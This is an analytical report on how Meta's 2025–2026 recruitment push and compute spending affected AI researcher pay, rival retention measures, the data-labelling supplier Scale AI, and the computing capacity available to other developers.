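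Shares in a private company are hard to sell, which makes cash from a rival more attractive. OpenAI addressed this by arranging for employees to sell shares to investors. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees were due to sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each, according to Goldman (2024). When Altman announced the August award, OpenAI was preparing another sale at a much higher price. The second sale may have helped persuade people to refuse Meta, although OpenAI had arranged such a sale before.

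### Anthropic's refusal to match

Anthropic kept its pay rules when Meta made offers to its staff. It gives each candidate a level when they join and does not negotiate that level. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Big Technology Podcast on 30 July 2025 that he had told the whole company on Slack it would not respond individually to Meta's offers (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

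Amodei argued on grounds of fairness that if Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dartboard and hits your name", you should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He thought Meta could seriously hurt Anthropic only if Anthropic panicked and damaged its own culture by treating people unfairly. There is also a practical argument against matching every offer, which is that it gives all employees a reason to seek one. Chen had also promised fairness, but OpenAI tried to combine it with counter-offers to individuals and a bonus for whole teams.

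Amodei said that far fewer people had left Anthropic than other companies, and that this was "not for lack of trying" on Meta's part. He said some employees would not even talk to Zuckerberg. The *Wall Street Journal*'s count of Meta's recruits supports his claim about departures. His claim about Meta's efforts is less certain, because The Decoder reported that Anthropic was not a major target for Meta's recruiters.

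Amodei said his staff stayed because they believed in Anthropic's mission, but they also had a financial reason. The company's revenue was growing so fast that they could expect their shares to become much more valuable, so they may have given up less money by refusing Meta than its offers suggest. A year later Amodei was worried that new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission, a source told Axios.

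Anthropic kept nearly all its researchers without matching Meta's offers. OpenAI might not have been able to do the same, because it faced more offers and had already shown its staff that an outside offer could lead to a raise.

### Non-competes at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind used contracts as well as pay. Some of its British employees had non-compete clauses, which barred them from working for a rival after they resigned. The ban could last six months, or a year for some senior researchers, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). One former employee said "That's forever in AI". Google kept paying them during the ban.

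DeepMind's non-compete clauses cannot be a response to Meta's superintelligence push, because they predate it. TechRepublic's article about them appeared on 14 April 2025. A month earlier, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" about their contracts. Heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* noted that Meta was already one of the rivals the clauses kept people from joining. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

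British courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable, but California courts do not enforce them, so the clauses gave Google little protection where most of its American rivals recruit. In 2023 California extended its ban to agreements signed elsewhere, and some British researchers were considering moving to the state to escape their contracts.

Google had also improved pay before Meta's campaign became public. By May 2025 it had given AI researchers extra shares outside the normal yearly cycle and shortened vesting on some packages from four years to three, Reuters reported. Faster vesting makes each year at the company more valuable, but employees have less to lose by leaving once their shares have vested.

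These measures did not preserve DeepMind's position in Europe. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%, Nolan reported. Zeki named Mistral and Anthropic as the main beneficiaries, so Meta's hiring can explain only part of the fall. The non-competes may even have put some candidates off, since anyone joining had to consider how hard it would be to leave.

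Non-competes are the retention method most likely to slow the field, because a researcher who spends a year on paid leave produces nothing for either employer. If Meta's offers led more DeepMind researchers to resign, some of that lost work was an indirect effect of the push.

### xAI, Microsoft and Apple

xAI shortened its vesting cliff in the summer of 2025, after OpenAI's April change and around the time of Meta's campaign. The company may have been responding to either, or to both. Elon Musk, its founder, had been competing with OpenAI for engineers for more than a year. In April 2024 he accused OpenAI of recruiting from Tesla, his car company, with "massive compensation offers", according to Fortune (2024).

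Microsoft is better known for recruiting than for retention. According to Windows Central, it was paying AI software engineers up to $377,611, about $120,000 more than the average in its Azure cloud division. By 2026, its cash-heavy offers were drawing people away from DeepMind. Apple lost the head of its models team to Meta, but it sued OpenAI for allegedly seeking confidential information from job candidates.

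### Which measures answered Meta

The table applies the tests of timing, earlier trend, stated motive and common cause to the main measures.

| Measure | Date | Evidence that it answered Meta | Evidence of another cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's counter-offers | June 2025 | Chen and Bosworth both described them | OpenAI had made similar offers to keep people from joining start-ups |
| OpenAI's special award | August 2025 | It followed Chen's promise and covered far more people than earlier bonuses | xAI and Thinking Machines were recruiting too |
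| OpenAI's six-month cliff | April 2025 | None | It came before the push |
| End of OpenAI's cliff | December 2025 | Meta was one of several competitors for staff | It continued the April change |
| xAI's shorter cliff | Summer 2025 | Timing only | OpenAI had already shortened its own |
| DeepMind's non-competes and faster vesting | By May 2025 | None | They came before the push |
| Anthropic's refusal to match | By July 2025 | Amodei spoke about Zuckerberg's offers | Anthropic kept an existing policy |

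The August award is the clearest case of a large change that Meta helped cause. Without Meta, OpenAI probably would not have given bonuses to 1,000 people that month, though it would very likely have kept paying millions to individual researchers whom rivals wanted, and its growing revenue would have supported further raises. The end of the vesting cliff is much harder to attribute to Meta. OpenAI was already moving in that direction, and by December its most urgent worry was Google. Fortune described OpenAI's eight-week "code red" as an effort to fend off its resurgent rival.

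Most of the award went to people who would have stayed anyway. If it cost an illustrative $770 million and prevented 50 departures, OpenAI would have spent about $15 million to prevent each one. That could still be worthwhile for OpenAI if losing those people would have delayed its models. But the award added little research to the field as a whole, because the same people kept doing the same jobs.

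## Researcher pay across the industry

OpenAI gave its August award to about 50 people for every researcher it had lost to Meta. Pay increases can spread like this because an employee's pay depends partly on what other companies would offer them, and because colleagues compare what they earn.

Suppose a researcher's work is worth $12 million a year to her employer, company A, and company B would pay at most $5 million for it. A can keep her for slightly more than $5 million, gaining about $7 million a year. If company C is then willing to pay $10 million, A has to pay slightly more than that to keep her. Her pay doubles even though she stays in the same job at A. She changes companies only if C values her work more than A does.

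| Bidders | Most that each would pay | Her pay | Her employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $12 million, $5 million | just over $5 million | A |
| A, B and C | $12 million, $5 million, $10 million | just over $10 million | A |
| A, B and a keener C | $12 million, $5 million, $15 million | just over $12 million | C |

This happens only when good candidates are scarce. If a hundred people outside the leading laboratories could do her job, C would hire some of them for much less and A would have nothing to match. Meta wanted people who had already built frontier models, and most of them worked for its rivals.

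Now suppose A employs nine other researchers on $5 million each, none of whom C has approached. They hear about her raise, and A gives each of them $2 million more so that they do not look for other offers. Keeping her now costs A $28 million, with $10 million going to her and $18 million to her colleagues, though her work is worth only $12 million. A would do better to let her go, unless C then came back for the other nine. Anthropic's refusal to match Meta, which Amodei defended as fair, may therefore also have been cheaper.

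### The reported offers

Ruoming Pang's pay package is the best supported of the very large ones. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, relays a Bloomberg report that Meta had agreed to pay the former Apple executive about $200 million over several years. Bloomberg named him, and he took the job, but he left for OpenAI after about seven months. If the money had accrued evenly over four years, he would have earned about $29 million by then, and he would normally have lost any unvested shares.

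The claim that Meta offered up to $300 million over four years is weaker, because the figure is a maximum for unnamed people and Meta called it false. Lutz writes that some recruits stood to earn more than $100 million in their first year and that their shares often vested immediately. Lutz names no source for either detail, and Fortune drafted the article with generative AI before editing it. Immediate vesting would also be a strange choice for such large awards, because it would give recruits little reason to stay.

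The most famous figure comes from Sam Altman, who said on the *Uncapped* podcast that Meta was offering many people on his team "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more than that in yearly pay. A signing bonus is normally cash paid soon after an employee joins. Meta's Andrew Bosworth disputed the claim, and Lutz notes that other reports also doubted the signing bonuses but agreed that the sums were large. Most likely, some packages were worth about $100 million, mostly in shares over several years, and Altman described them as upfront cash.

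Neither Altman nor Bosworth was neutral, and Bosworth was talking to Meta employees who earned far less than the newcomers. According to Lutz, Meta's best-paid research engineers had base salaries of up to $440,000, which shares and bonuses could double or triple. Pang's package, spread over four years, would have been worth nearly 40 times the highest of those totals each year. This gap gave Meta its own problem with equal treatment and a good reason to play down the offers. Altman's complaint may have made things worse for OpenAI, since every researcher who heard it learned what a rival might pay.

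The $1.5 billion package that Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch is the least useful figure for measuring pay. It could have reached that value only with top bonuses and exceptional share performance, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. Meta disputed the *Journal*'s description of the offer. Tulloch turned it down and joined a few months later on undisclosed terms. Some later coverage confused the offer he refused with the terms he accepted. For example, Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, describes a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion and who left after a year. This is almost certainly Tulloch, but there is no evidence that he joined on the terms he had refused.

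### What companies spend on their staff

Company accounts are a better guide to pay across the industry than offers to a few famous people. The Information reported that OpenAI's stock-based compensation (pay in shares or rights to shares) rose more than fivefold in 2024 to $4.4 billion. That was 119% of its revenue. Meta made its offers in 2025, so they did not cause this increase.

Fore (2026), *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reports that OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees and equaled 46.2% of revenue. That comes to about $6 billion. The percentages for 2024 and 2025 fit the audited revenue of $3.7 billion and $13.07 billion published in Zitron (2026), *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. OpenAI's stock-based pay therefore grew by about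 36% in 2025, the year of Meta's campaign, after growing by more than 400% in 2024.

Average share-based pay per employee may have fallen in 2025. OpenAI had about 3,000 full-time employees in August and about 4,000 by around the end of the year, so its workforce probably grew by more than 36% over the year. The average also doesn't show how researchers' pay changed, because OpenAI could have hired many salespeople on ordinary packages while giving its best researchers much more.

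The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* notes that the 2025 figure rests on projections. When The Information reported on OpenAI's plans in the summer, just after Meta's raid, the company was already projecting stock compensation at 45% of revenue, barely below the later figure of 46.2%. Either OpenAI's response to Meta was small next to what it already planned to spend, or the projection left out much of that response. The first explanation can explain most of the similarity between the two figures. If the August award cost an illustrative $770 million over two years, it added about $385 million a year, or 6% of the $6 billion.

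OpenAI was still an extreme case. Eighteen technology companies spent an average of about 6% of revenue on share-based pay in the year before they went public, according to an analysis by the pay-data firm Equilar cited by The Decoder. Google spent 14.6% and Facebook 5.9%. The Information reported that OpenAI expected its own percentage to fall below 10% by the end of the decade, but only because it expected revenue to rise sharply. Its spending on share-based pay was due to rise by $3 billion a year until 2030.

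Ingham (2026) reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that total staff costs in the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary rose from £60.7 million in 2024 to £258 million in 2025, when the subsidiary employed an average of 110 people. Share awards made up £168 million of the 2025 total, and wages and salaries £87.3 million. Pay per head more than doubled, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Total costs rose a little more than fourfold, so the workforce can have at most about doubled.

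That is a much steeper rise in pay per person than the company-wide figures suggest. It is consistent with OpenAI raising pay sharply for some groups in 2025, but it is weak evidence about researchers because the subsidiary also does commercial work, and a few senior hires can change the average in an office of 110 people.

Kabir reported that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per worker per month. That is about $1.28 million per worker a year. The average appears to be based on the 5,300 people who worked there at the end of September, so the true cost per worker was somewhat higher if Anthropic was still hiring quickly during the quarter. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) put revenue for the quarter at $17 billion, which means employee compensation was about 10% of revenue.

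| Measure | Total | Per worker | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.4 billion | no figure | Share-based pay only |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $6 billion | $1.5 million | Share-based pay only, from projections |
| OpenAI's British subsidiary, 2025 | £258 million | £2.3 million | Salaries, pensions, share awards and other benefits |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion | $107,000 a month | Employee compensation, probably including share awards |

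The table does not show whether OpenAI paid more or less than Anthropic, because the periods differ and OpenAI's company-wide figures leave out salaries. Some awards also vest only if a company goes public, and accountants usually record their cost once the listing happens. If Anthropic had many of those awards, its third-quarter figure leaves out a large cost that would have appeared in the fourth quarter.

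### Larger grants and rising share prices

The value of an employee's shares can rise because the company grants more of them or because the share price goes up. A rival's offers can directly affect the size of the grant but have much less influence on the share price, which depends mostly on what investors expect the company to earn.

Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 shows how much larger the second effect can be. Its staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, along with over 1.1 billion other share awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). An option's purchase price is fixed, normally at the share's value when the company grants the option. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each.

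The example of a hypothetical employee who received 100,000 shares when they were worth $2.91 each shows how the effect of doubling the grant compares with the effect of the rise in price.

| | Value at $2.91 | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 shares | $291,000 | $8.3 million |
| 200,000 shares | $582,000 | $16.6 million |

Doubling the grant doubles the employee's wealth, while the rise in the share price multiplies it by more than 28. The effects compound, so a raise that looked modest when Anthropic was small could be worth millions by the time it went public.

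Across the whole company, the rise in the share price gave holders of the 1.8 billion options a gain of about $144 billion at $83 a share, after paying the exercise price. The other awards were worth about $91 billion. Part of that was also appreciation, but how much depends on when Anthropic granted them. Appreciation therefore made up at least three-fifths of the $235 billion total. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) gives a similar total of $232 billion, or roughly $44 million per employee.

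Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, which added about $41 billion to the value of employees' holdings. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take six years to spend that much on staff. Meta did not cause this gain. Anthropic had refused to match Meta's offers, and investors were buying into a company whose revenue for the first nine months of 2026 had grown by 1,200%, to $33.24 billion. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $1.5 trillion at the listing.

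OpenAI employees gained in the same way. Fore reported a valuation of $830 billion in February 2026, and Ingham wrote that by October the company was reportedly seeking new funding at about $1.4 trillion. Before accounting for dilution from new shares, an employee with $1.5 million in shares at the lower valuation would have about $2.5 million at the higher one, a gain of $1 million without a new grant or a rival's offer.

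Rising valuations probably did more than bonuses to keep people at these two companies, and they made it more expensive for rivals to hire those people away.

### Who gained

The largest gains from Meta's offers went to a very small group. Meta signed about 50 people in the first summer, and only some of them can have received packages on the scale of Pang's. The roughly one thousand OpenAI employees who got the August award also did well, but gained much less.

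Pay also rose for AI engineers more broadly. Carta's Peter Walker wrote in December 2025 that pay for AI and machine-learning engineers had risen by more than 30% in 12 months, well above the earlier trend of very roughly 6% a year for top pay between 2017 and 2023. But about half of those 12 months came before Meta's campaign, and OpenAI's jump in share-based pay in 2024 suggests that pay at the leading laboratories was climbing much faster by then. Meta may have prolonged a rise that was already under way.

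Pay did not rise for everyone in technology. Walker also found that the average package for a startup employee hired in 2025 contained 50% fewer shares than in 2022, though this does not measure the shares' value. The drop suggests that Meta did not simply raise pay for all technical workers. Startups that needed AI researchers still had to pay heavily for them. Tim Tully, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune in 2025 that research scientists could get share grants of $2 million to $4 million at a company raising its fourth main round of funding, Fore reported. A startup of that size could afford a few such people at most, and losing one would harm it more than each departure harmed OpenAI.

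Meta's effect on junior pay is harder to assess. Many salaries at OpenAI start at over $200,000, and the company advertised a software engineering internship at $60 an hour, or about $125,000 over a full year. This pay is generous, but there is no sign that Meta's offers caused it. New graduates are also much easier to replace than people who have trained a frontier model, so a third bidder has less effect on their pay.

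Junior employees gained mainly by being at the right company when it grew. Cameron cites estimates that nearly every Anthropic employee became a millionaire on paper at the listing and that up to 2,800 had holdings worth more than $10 million. By those estimates, 600 early employees held more than $100 million, while Fore cites a more cautious figure of at least 400. The largest holdings raise the $44 million average well above what a typical recent hire owned.

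Universities could not have matched such offers. Shares made up about two-thirds of staff costs at OpenAI's British subsidiary, and universities have no shares to offer. The effect on universities is more likely to appear in unfilled posts and departures than in professors' salaries. Chinese developers have no comparable public measure of researchers' pay, so it is unclear whether Meta's offers raised pay there.

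### Higher pay and the supply of researchers

Higher pay for the same people mostly transfers money from a company's shareholders to its employees. OpenAI pays much of it in new shares, which reduce existing investors' stakes but use little of the cash it needs for chips. An extra $385 million a year for the August award would be about 2% of the $19.18 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. Over half of that spending went to Microsoft, most likely for the computing used to train models. Higher pay therefore probably did little to slow OpenAI's research.

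The pay rises could still speed up the field if they brought in people who would otherwise have done something else. A student who started a five-year doctorate in autumn 2025 because of Meta's offers would finish in 2030, so any new researchers who arrived by the end of 2026 must have come from fields that use similar skills, such as physics, mathematics and ordinary software engineering.

People were already entering the field in large numbers. Anthropic's staff grew from 85 to 300 in 2023 and OpenAI's from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. By September 2026 Anthropic employed 5,300. These figures include sales and administrative staff, and some of the growth came from hiring researchers away from other laboratories. Still, two companies with about 1,000 employees between them could not have grown to more than 9,000 by exchanging staff with rivals. Most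 of the newcomers were probably responding to the growth of AI as a whole, since Anthropic's workforce more than tripled in 2023, long before Zuckerberg started making offers.

More people also wanted these jobs than the laboratories would hire. By 2026, candidates were paying for interview coaching. Aline Lerner, founder of the coaching company Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars to raise one's salary by $200,000 "makes sense" (Fortune, 2026). Coaching may change who gets a job, but it doesn't increase the number of jobs. When good applicants are already waiting, higher pay adds few researchers, because the number depends on how many people a company can supply with computing capacity and useful work.

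Higher pay matters more for the rarest skills, where companies don't have good applicants waiting. Even there, it may partly reduce the supply of researchers, because those who become rich can afford to stop working. Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. An employee with the average holding of $44 million could have sold $4.4 million worth on the first day. Some will retire early or start companies, though this wealth came from Anthropic's valuation and would have existed without Meta.

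A small effect on career choices could eventually outweigh the effect of Meta's own recruitment. Suppose, guessing at both numbers, that the push raised expected pay in the field by 5% and that each 1% of extra pay eventually increased the number of researchers by 0.5%. The workforce, which Zeki Data counted at 20,900 in August 2026, would then grow by 2.5%. That is about 520 people, or ten times as many as Meta signed in the summer of 2025. However, most would be beginners, and many would arrive only towards the end of the decade.

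## Effects on shared suppliers of training data and computing capacity

Frontier developers buy training data and computing capacity from many of the same companies, so Meta could affect its rivals without hiring any of their staff. Meta might learn what a supplier's other customers were working on if it bought part of that supplier. It might also buy so much of what a supplier could deliver that other customers had to pay more or wait longer.

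### What Scale AI sold to Meta's rivals

Scale earned most of its money by giving AI developers access to specialists who write and label examples for their models. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) describes specialists ranging from historians to scientists, some with doctorates. Developers use the examples in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns to give better answers. As models improved, developers needed more sophisticated examples, and one annotation could cost as much as $100. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had paid Scale and similar firms billions of dollars in recent years, according to The Information.

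It is hard to buy this work without revealing something. If a developer orders 20,000 worked solutions to chemistry problems and supplies a grading guide, the supplier can guess which skill the developer's next model lacks and see what the developer considers a good answer. Reuters reported that customers also often shared proprietary data and prototype products with Scale, and that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities to a rival.

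Scale's executives promised not to give Meta other customers' confidential information, according to *OpenAI drops Scale AI as a data provider following Meta deal*, aggregoctt's repost of a TechCrunch article. Meta's lack of voting rights made the promise more credible, but Wang, who now ran Meta's AI work, still sat on Scale's board. Customers could leave Scale to hide future projects from him, but not anything he already knew.

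### Which customers left

Of the customers leaving Scale or reducing their work with it, Google spent the most. It paid Scale about $150 million in 2024, or 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Reuters' sources said Google had been trying to diversify its suppliers for more than a year, but that the Meta deal led it to seek an end to all its key contracts with Scale. It talked to several of Scale's competitors that week. Google declined to comment, so Reuters' account is good evidence that it planned to leave but does not prove that it stopped buying from Scale altogether. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking to leave.

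OpenAI's departure from Scale is weaker evidence of the deal's effect than the headlines suggested. Fortune (2025) reported on 16 June that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said the company would keep working with Scale. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing the work out. But Reuters' sources said OpenAI had decided to pull back several months before the deal, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta* also attributes the decision to other causes. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been looking for more specialised data.

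If Google cancelled all its work with Scale, Scale lost about $200 million in expected revenue over a full year, plus whatever Microsoft and xAI would have spent. Its work for the US government and for companies such as self-driving car makers was more likely to continue. Scale later cut more than 500 contractor positions, according to *Scale AI Slashed Contractors as Surge AI Quietly Hit $1.4B Run Rate* (Pietro R., 2026), an article on a jobs site for data workers.

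### Who gained, and whether anyone slowed down

Scale's competitors said they benefited immediately. The head of Handshake told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight", and the head of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year, about as much as Google's entire account with Scale. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described a "huge influx of demand", while Turing's chief executive said that leading labs now considered a supplier's neutrality essential. All four companies were trying to win Scale's customers, so they had an incentive to report strong demand.

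Surge AI was already bigger than Scale, with revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Soon after the Meta deal, it hired advisers to raise up to $1 billion, its first outside capital, at a valuation above $15 billion. OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* links the plan to customers leaving Scale. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates that Surge had $1.2 billion in annualised revenue in 2024, mostly from about a dozen frontier labs, and Pietro R. puts the figure at $1.4 billion by May 2026. These estimates are rough, but growth of $200 million in well over a year would be modest for a company that had taken over most of Scale's business. Scale's work probably spread across several firms, and some may have moved in-house, since Foody said many labs now wanted to employ their own data labellers.

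Leaving Scale probably inconvenienced Meta's rivals for some weeks. A new supplier has to find suitable specialists and learn the customer's standards, and the customer has to check the results. But Google already used other suppliers, and two of Reuters' sources said its contracts allowed it to leave quickly. The specialists could follow the work to another company. There is no public sign that the switch delayed a frontier model.

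Meta may have changed suppliers too. Moneyoval reports that researchers in TBD Lab doubted the quality of Scale's data and came to rely more on Surge and Mercor. Moneyoval is a weak source, though Sacra also lists Meta among Surge's main customers. If the report is right, Meta and its rivals were soon buying from the same firms again, and the main effect of the Scale deal on this market was to move orders from Scale to other suppliers.

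### Meta's contracts for chips and outside capacity

Computing capacity is harder to replace because it depends on scarce chips, buildings and electricity. Meta told investors in October 2025 that its computing needs had grown beyond what it expected a quarter earlier, and that it would build data centres and rent from outside cloud providers. Two of those providers, CoreWeave and Nebius, are "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

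SiliconANGLE's *Meta strikes expanded $14.2B AI infrastructure deal with CoreWeave* (2025) takes the size of the first large contract from a regulatory filing. CoreWeave itself announced its second contract with Meta. Morgan Lewis (2026), Nebius's law firm, gives the value of both Nebius agreements. *Meta and AMD Announce New AI Infrastructure Deal Worth Billions* (Velazquez, 2026) reports the AMD deal, and *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026) reports the Crusoe deals. Sizes in gigawatts refer to the electric power the equipment uses.

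| Date | Supplier | Size | Timing of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | CoreWeave | up to $14.2 billion | Through 2031, with an option for 2032 |
| Late 2025 | Nebius | about $3 billion | Over five years |
| 24 February 2026 | AMD | up to 6 gigawatts of chips | First shipments in the second half of 2026 |
| 16 March 2026 | Nebius | $12 billion, plus up to $15 billion | From early 2027 |
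| April 2026 | CoreWeave | about $21 billion | 2027 to 2032 |
| June 2026 | Crusoe | about 1.6 gigawatts | Not stated |

Meta had $349.31 billion of commitments it could not cancel as of 30 June 2026, mostly for cloud capacity and technical infrastructure, according to a company filing cited in Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. In July, Meta signed further data-centre leases worth about $68 billion.

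Meta's contractual commitments due furthest in the future rose from $27.95 billion to $81.19 billion between the second and third quarters of 2025, according to OpenCapital's *Other Contractual Commitments*. The increase began soon after Meta founded Meta Superintelligence Labs. The timing is consistent with the superintelligence push, but also with the boom in demand that led other companies to sign large contracts in the same months.

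### Crowding out and financing new supply

A large buyer leaves less for others when supply cannot grow quickly. If a cloud provider has 100,000 chips to rent this year and Meta rents 30,000, the other customers must share the remaining 70,000, possibly at higher prices, or look elsewhere.

Meta shared some computing providers with its rivals. CoreWeave earned 71% of its revenue from Microsoft in the second quarter of 2025 and had contracts worth about $22.4 billion with OpenAI, according to RCR Wireless News' *CoreWeave signs $14.2 billion Meta deal to supply AI compute*. OpenAI had recently added up to $6.5 billion to those contracts, so Meta's demand did not shut OpenAI out. Meta's demand could more plausibly limit rivals' access to the newest chips. Both of its 2026 neocloud contracts include some of the first large deployments of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, and new chips are usually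 scarcest just after release.

Over a longer period, the same contracts can increase supply, because a provider with several years of guaranteed payments can borrow to build data centres that lenders would otherwise consider too risky. Under Meta's contracts, AMD was to start shipping chips within about ten months of the agreement, Nebius needed most of a year to provide its dedicated capacity, and the leases signed in July 2026 start in 2027 and 2028. A purchase may therefore leave other buyers with less capacity for a year or two, until the capacity it paid for is ready.

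Part of Meta's second Nebius contract may not reduce the computing capacity available to other developers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Meta committed to buying up to $15 billion of capacity that Nebius is building for other customers. According to Parameter, a less reliable source, the commitment covers only capacity that Nebius has not sold to someone else. On those terms, Meta reduces Nebius's risk of being left with unsold capacity, which makes it safer for Nebius to build more, while other developers can still buy the capacity first.

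The AMD deal could also help other buyers by strengthening an alternative to Nvidia. AMD gave Meta the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, in stages as chip shipments grow. Meta therefore gains if AMD's chips succeed. The benefit for other developers is only partial, though, because AMD and Nvidia both depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced chips.

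### Separating Meta's demand from everyone else's

Computing capacity was already short before Meta's push. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said at the start of 2025 that the company had more demand for cloud computing than it could meet, and this was still true in October.

Computing capacity was still scarce in July 2026. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that the company was getting many offers for its compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". He had an interest in persuading investors that expensive data centres were valuable. If he was right, the price of capacity rose after Meta bought it, but that does not show who drove it up. An index of chip, memory or rental prices would not show this by itself either, because it would reflect demand from all buyers.

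Meta's share of infrastructure spending at least limits how large its effect can have been. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta expected capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. It also cites an estimate by Melissa Otto of S&P Global that spending on technology infrastructure would rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. The shares below use the midpoint of Meta's forecast for each year.

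| | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $71 billion | $140 billion | 97% |
| All other companies | $333 billion | $650 billion | 95% |
| **Meta's share** | **17.6%** | **17.7%** | |

If Meta had kept its spending at the 2025 level, the total for 2026 would have been about 9%, or $69 billion, lower. That is a generous upper limit on the direct effect of the push, because Meta would almost certainly have increased its spending anyway. If its spending had grown at the same rate as everyone else's, the total would have been only $1 billion or $2 billion lower. Both calculations assume that other companies would have spent the same amount regardless of what Meta spent.

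These figures leave out most of the capacity Meta rents, which is counted in its suppliers' budgets. The CoreWeave and Nebius contracts total up to $65 billion over five years or more, or roughly $12 billion a year. That is about 1.5% of the sector's spending in 2026, and most of the capacity arrives after that. Meta's other committed cloud contracts would raise its share further.

How much an extra 9% of demand hurts other buyers depends on how quickly supply can grow:

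price rise ≈ extra demand ÷ (supply response + demand response)

The two responses are the percentages by which suppliers produce more, and other buyers purchase less, for each 1% rise in price. In both cases below, other buyers purchase 1% less for each 1% rise. If suppliers cannot produce any more, the price rises by 9% and the other buyers give up everything that Meta gains. If suppliers can produce 2% more for each 1% rise, the price rises by only 3%. New supply then provides two-thirds of Meta's extra purchases, and the other buyers give up the remaining third. These responses are guesses, but the first case resembles the months after a large order and the second resembles the market a few years later.

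Meta does not use all the chips that other developers could have bought for frontier models. Zuckerberg said a substantial amount of its compute went to training, with the rest going to advertising, content recommendations and new products. If another developer would have trained a frontier model on a chip that Meta uses to recommend Instagram videos, Meta's purchase slows frontier development.

### Renting capacity to rivals

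Meta could also pass some of its capacity back to other developers. By July 2026, it was building a business to sell spare compute (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). Later that month, Anthropic was in early talks to rent $10 billion worth (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute*). Anthropic would have paid in monthly instalments over two years (The News International, 2026, *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal*). That is about $417 million a month, or a third of the $1.25 billion a month in Anthropic's existing arrangement with SpaceX.

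Such a deal would let Anthropic use capacity that Meta had financed, although probably at a higher price than Meta paid. It would also make Anthropic partly dependent on a competitor. Rivals could rent only part of Meta's compute, because Zuckerberg expected to earn more from AI services that run on it. He told investors that it would be "foolish" to sell all of it for a short-term profit.

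## Spending commitments by competitors

Meta's infrastructure budget nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, but its share of spending hardly changed because other companies' budgets nearly doubled too. Those companies may have been responding to Meta, or to the same demand that Meta saw.

Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have the largest annual capital expenditure budgets among Meta's competitors. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, while Amazon and Microsoft build many of the data centres that Anthropic and OpenAI rent. Because a frontier developer can rent much more computing capacity while spending little on its own facilities, its contracts should be counted separately from the annual budgets of the companies that build for it.

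### Annual budgets since January 2025

The table gives each company's forecast of its annual capital expenditure. The companies gave the 2025 forecasts to investors or the public at the time. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the 2026 forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Year covered | Meta | Alphabet | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2025 | $60–65 billion | about $75 billion | about $100 billion | about $80 billion (year to June) |
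| October 2025 | 2025 | $70–72 billion | $91–93 billion | about $125 billion | no full-year figure |
| Early 2026 | 2026 | $115–135 billion | $175–185 billion | $200 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) |
| July 2026 | 2026 | $130–145 billion | $195–205 billion | $220 billion | $175 billion |
| October 2026 | 2026 | $135–145 billion | $195–205 billion | $220 billion | $170 billion |

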